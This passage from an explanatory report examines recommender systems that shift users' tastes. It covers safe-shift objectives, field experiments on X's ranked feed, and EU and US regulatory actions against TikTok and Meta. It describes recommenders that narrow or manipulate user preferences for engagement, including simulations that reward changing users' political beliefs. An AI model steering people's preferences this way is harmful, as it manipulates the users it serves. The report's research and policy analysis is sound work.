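Asking people beforehand guards against this problem, but a person who has never enjoyed opera may refuse the introduction and miss something they would have loved. A designer can be fairly confident about a shift that the person wanted beforehand and is still glad of afterwards. When the two answers differ, someone has to decide which one to follow.

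### How the user would have changed anyway

Safe shifts avoid part of this judgement by comparing the user with what would have happened without the system. The result depends on how well the chosen baseline represents the system's absence. In the news app, a random recommender shows each kind of content half the time, so in the long run half of its readers have a narrowed taste. Narrow content is worth 0.55 under this "natural" mixture of tastes and the varied mix only 0.35, so the comparison rates the shift towards narrow tastes as safe when it was supposed to flag it.

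The natural course is not always good either. If a reader would have become absorbed in the feud without any app, a system that aims to reproduce that outcome does not help them.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 study that random recommendations are only an approximation, and that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete. They intend the comparison to flag policies that move people far from the baseline, so that a reviewer can decide whether the change is a problem. Despite the objection, the comparison can still be used this way if designers check more than one baseline. They could also keep a group of real users on a simpler feed, much as Pinterest keeps a group without new Pins, and measure the difference instead of predicting it.

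### What each remedy gives up

A penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from the shift. If the news app maximises clicks plus the value of each item to the reader's original taste, narrow content scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and the varied mix 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the app still chooses narrow content. It switches to the varied mix only if the original taste has more than 1.5 times the weight of current clicks. Adding the random baseline with equal weight widens narrow content's lead, to 1.65 against 1.35.

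The other approach is to change the reward. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives in the 2024 paper and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The table shows six of them applied to the news app. Where an objective needs a baseline without the recommender, the baseline is a reader who browses the varied mix, except in the third row, where it is random recommendations.

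| Objective | What the news app shows a new reader | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Only the next click | Varied mix | Long-run gains, and any warning of delayed costs such as lost trust |
| Value to the reader's original taste | Varied mix | Tastes the reader would come to value; an already narrow taste stays narrow |
| Value to the reader's natural taste | Narrow content | Any improvement on how the reader would have changed anyway |
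| Value to the reader's final taste | Narrow content | Protection against manipulation, since only the changed reader's opinion counts |
| Clicks, with tastes evolving exactly as without the app | Varied mix | Welcome influence as well as unwelcome |
| At least as good as no app according to every possible taste, and otherwise as good as possible | Varied mix | Nearly all freedom to act when tastes conflict |

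The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose, protects every version of the reader. In the news app it allows only the baseline, because even one piece of narrow content leaves the reader worse off by the standard of their original taste. Kanwal and Tran criticise it as likely to recommend inaction in most real cases.

A company that already knows which content is harmful has an easier task. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) looks for policies that balance clicks against harm while accounting for how recommendations change users' interests. On partly simulated film data, these policies did better than the alternatives on clicks and harm together. The approach can limit a shift towards content known to be harmful, but it does not address a gradual loss of variety among harmless items.

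All of this assumes that the operator wants to avoid shifting users' preferences, but an operator could also shift them on purpose. The simulations in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) reward the recommender for changing users' political beliefs. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) describes "proactive" systems that shift preferences deliberately, for uses that include advertising.

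Regret becomes meaningful again once a designer has chosen and defended an objective, because it then measures how far the app falls short of that objective. If the reward is the reader's original taste, the app that keeps to the varied mix has no regret, and the narrowing app has a regret of 0.2 at every step. But clicks no longer reveal this reward once the reader's taste has moved, so the app has to learn the original taste early or ask the reader about it.

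## Social media feeds: field experiments and regulators

Simulating a feed requires assumptions about how people's tastes respond to it. In field experiments, researchers avoid those assumptions by changing what real users see and surveying them afterwards. But they seldom know how the platform ranks posts, so they can measure a feed's effect without learning which part of the algorithm caused it.

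### Switching X's ranking on and off

X, formerly Twitter, offers two feeds. One shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The other, the default, uses an algorithm to rank those posts, hide some of them and add posts from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to keep to a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before and 3,759 the ranked one.

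The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who had to change feed and people who stayed on their old one.

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
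| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Each of the first five differences in the middle column would arise by chance less than 3% of the time, and the sixth about 6% of the time. Nothing in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Across all questions on policy and current events, the ranked feed moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. That shift would take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Neither change of feed affected party loyalty or *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party.

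Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the ranking was on. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. Users who saw more conservative activists began to follow some of them, and kept following them after leaving the ranked feed. In MDP terms, the list of followed accounts is part of the state. Switching the ranking off changes the policy, but the chronological feed still draws on a list that the old policy influenced.

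The group that switched the ranking off was three times as large as the other, so its null result isn't due to a lack of data. If switching it off had undone the effect on views of the Trump investigations, the share of people calling them unacceptable would have fallen by about 5.5 points. It fell by 1 point, and a fall of more than about 3.6 points would be hard to reconcile with the data.

But the people on the chronological feed had at some point left the default, and they may respond to ranking differently from people who never did. Seven weeks may also be too short to undo the effects of years on a ranked feed.

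### Why Meta's users did not change

These results help explain an earlier study that seemed to show that feed algorithms had no political influence. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The researchers reported in 2023 that these users engaged less and saw a different mix of political content, but they detected no change in the users' polarisation or political attitudes.

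The Meta study only switched ranking off, so it corresponds to the last column of the table, where X's users did not change either. It can't show what happened when people first started using the algorithm. Neither study found that any feed changed affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues did find effects on views of current events, which are probably less fixed than party loyalty.

The platforms also differ in what people post and what their owners want, so a result from X in 2023 may not hold for Facebook. X's own ranking could have changed since the experiment.

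### Moving selected posts up or down

Whole feeds differ in many ways at once, but a browser extension lets researchers change one thing at a time without the platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), an extension intercepted each batch of 35 posts, five of them adverts, before X displayed it. The extension used a classifier to identify political posts, then moved those that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down, depending on the participant's group.

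The experiment ran for ten days with 1,256 people. Those who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Gauthier and colleagues may have found no effect on polarisation because switching a whole algorithm changes many kinds of post at once, and their effects can cancel out. The two-point change is small, and a ten-day experiment can't show whether it lasts.

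*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, using an extension that could add posts as well as reorder them. Each ranking went to one seventh of the participants, and the other two sevenths were the control group. According to the paper's title, the outcome was less polarisation without a loss of engagement.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension between July and September 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 (31%) still had it on 10 January. People who disliked their new feed could remove the extension, so those who kept it may have been the ones who liked the change or hardly noticed it. The team recruited only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, and scrolling on a phone may work differently.

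### Engagement and what people say they want

Switching users on X from the chronological feed to the ranked feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but did not significantly affect their life satisfaction. This is weak evidence of a gap between engagement and satisfaction, since life satisfaction depends on much besides one app.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the gap more directly on Twitter by asking users about individual posts from both feeds. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more hostility to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them. When the researchers instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but people may also have seen more posts that agreed with their existing views.

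### What outsiders cannot see

Gauthier and colleagues could measure which posts X promoted but not why, because at least three explanations would produce a similar feed. A myopic system might promote activists because it predicts that their posts will attract replies. A system that plans ahead might have learned that people who follow activists come back more often. The company might also have favoured some content deliberately.

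X had published its source code a few months before the experiment, but code alone doesn't show what a trained model has learned from its data. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering, described in the previous section, would require retraining the system as if recommendations could not change users, which only the company can do.

Outsiders therefore can't attribute a harm they see on a feed to reinforcement learning, or to exploration, without further evidence. A feed that shows someone more and more videos about dieting could come from a system that only predicts the next view. The system might even explore too little, like the travel app that only suggests the park. Regulators can investigate the cause more easily because they can demand internal documents and data.

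### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets four duties that directly affect recommenders. The first applies to all online platforms except the smallest, and the other three apply to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

- Article 27 requires a platform to explain in its terms and conditions the main parameters of its recommender, why they matter, and any options users have to change them.
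- Article 34 requires an assessment of *systemic risks*, including risks to users' wellbeing, and of how the design of the recommender influences them.
- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- Article 38 requires at least one option for each recommender that does not rely on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their preferences.

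How much these duties achieve depends on how seriously a platform assesses its own system. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. The company acknowledged that its recommendations may narrow what people see, and that watching similar videos repeatedly may harm wellbeing even if each video follows the rules. But it rated these risks only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

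TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models that avoid showing a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. Isola points out that the report doesn't state how much repetition these models allow. This limit matters because a rule against two videos on the same theme in a row would still let someone who watches 200 videos a day see 100 on that theme. TikTok also supported its lower rating with figures on the removal of videos that break its rules, but the dispersion models deal with videos that don't.

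### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok more than two years ago and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The first, in February, concerned addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission argued that constant new content pushes users into an "autopilot mode" and that TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also judged TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss.

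The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The second set, in July, dealt mainly with strangers' access to minors' accounts, not with ranking. *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (McNeil, 2026), which covers this set, also includes a Commission estimate that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app. The estimate doesn't measure how much of that use the ranking causes.

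The third set, on 6 November, concerned the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, European officials called this the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

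The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). Regulators consider the existing "not interested" button ineffective at reducing how often harmful content appears. TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

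Giving explicit preferences more weight may change little if viewing time still counts. Suppose someone watches videos about break-ups for 50 seconds on average and cooking videos for 30, but tells the app they want cooking and not break-ups. The app ranks videos by expected seconds, plus a bonus for topics the person asked for and an equal penalty for topics they rejected. With a bonus of five seconds, break-ups still rank above cooking, by 45 to 35. Cooking comes first only if the bonus exceeds ten seconds. Dropping viewing time altogether, as the Commission demands, would avoid this problem, although likes and comments could produce a similar ranking.

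TikTok can still reply to the evidence before a final decision. In a round-up on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) described its finding of a breach as preliminary. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual turnover. Stokel-Walker applies that limit to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025. On that basis, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

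Meta faces a parallel case. In July, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) raised similar objections to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommenders. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender less focused on engagement. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the finding's legal basis as contestable and the announcement as partly strategic and symbolic.

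The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November, would cover some of the same features. The Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) presents it as a way to tackle unfair online commercial practices. Isola expects it to require controls for disabling features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The European Parliament and the member states' Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

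### Verdicts and state laws in the United States

American courts have heard claims for damages over the same designs. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles plaintiff was a young woman who says she became addicted to the platforms as a child.

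The jury awarded her $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and by mid-July both companies had appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns readers against celebrating the verdicts.

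The verdict concerns one person's use of two services, and the jury did not have to decide how the services' ranking algorithms learn. It is therefore evidence that a court can hold a company liable for a design that keeps a child hooked, but not that the design involved planning or exploration.

State legislatures have regulated ranking more directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Senate Bill 976, both from 2024, bar platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, such a feed selects or orders posts using information about the user. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law as a restriction on speech, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand.

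### Which part of the decision model each rule reaches

These rules apply to different parts of an MDP, so they prevent different harms. The table includes the Minnesota law on product experiments, which is relevant to exploration.

| Rule or requested change | Part of the model it reaches | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the main parameters (DSA) | None directly, but users learn something about the reward and the state | The policy |
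| Option without profiling (DSA) | The state, for users who choose the option | The reward |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk (DSA) | Potentially every part | Whatever the platform's own assessment overlooks |
| Dropping viewing time, more weight on explicit preferences | The reward | How far ahead the system plans |
| Breaks, no infinite scroll | The number of steps in a session | The choice at each step |
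| Damages for harm to minors | The reward, if the company counts expected damages as a cost | The state and exploration |
| State limits on minors' feeds | The state, for minors without a parent's consent | Adults' feeds |
| Experiment disclosure (Minnesota) | Exploration, through publicity alone | How much the system explores |

If a user chooses an option without profiling, the feed can no longer learn that person's parameter θ. A chronological feed is one way to provide this option. The X experiment suggests that switching may come too late to reverse the ranked feed's earlier effects, because people who moved to a chronological feed kept the accounts they had followed under the ranked one.

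None of the rules limits how far ahead a recommender may plan. Breaks shorten a session, which matters if the system plans only to the end of it. In the news app of the previous section, narrowing a reader's taste is worthwhile only when at least eight recommendations remain. A system that plans over months would have the same incentive after the break as before it. A regulator would have to ask for the training objective to find out which kind of system a platform runs, and the clearest basis for that request is the duty under Article 34 to assess the recommender's design.

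Using ratings instead of viewing time as the reward can also prolong exploration, because every video yields a viewing time but people rate few of the videos they watch. If someone watches 200 videos a day and rates one in a hundred, a system that learns only from ratings receives two responses a day instead of 200. It would take much longer to learn that person's tastes and would make more poor recommendations in the meantime. Asking new users a few questions would shorten that period, as it does for the city guide that asks visitors their type.
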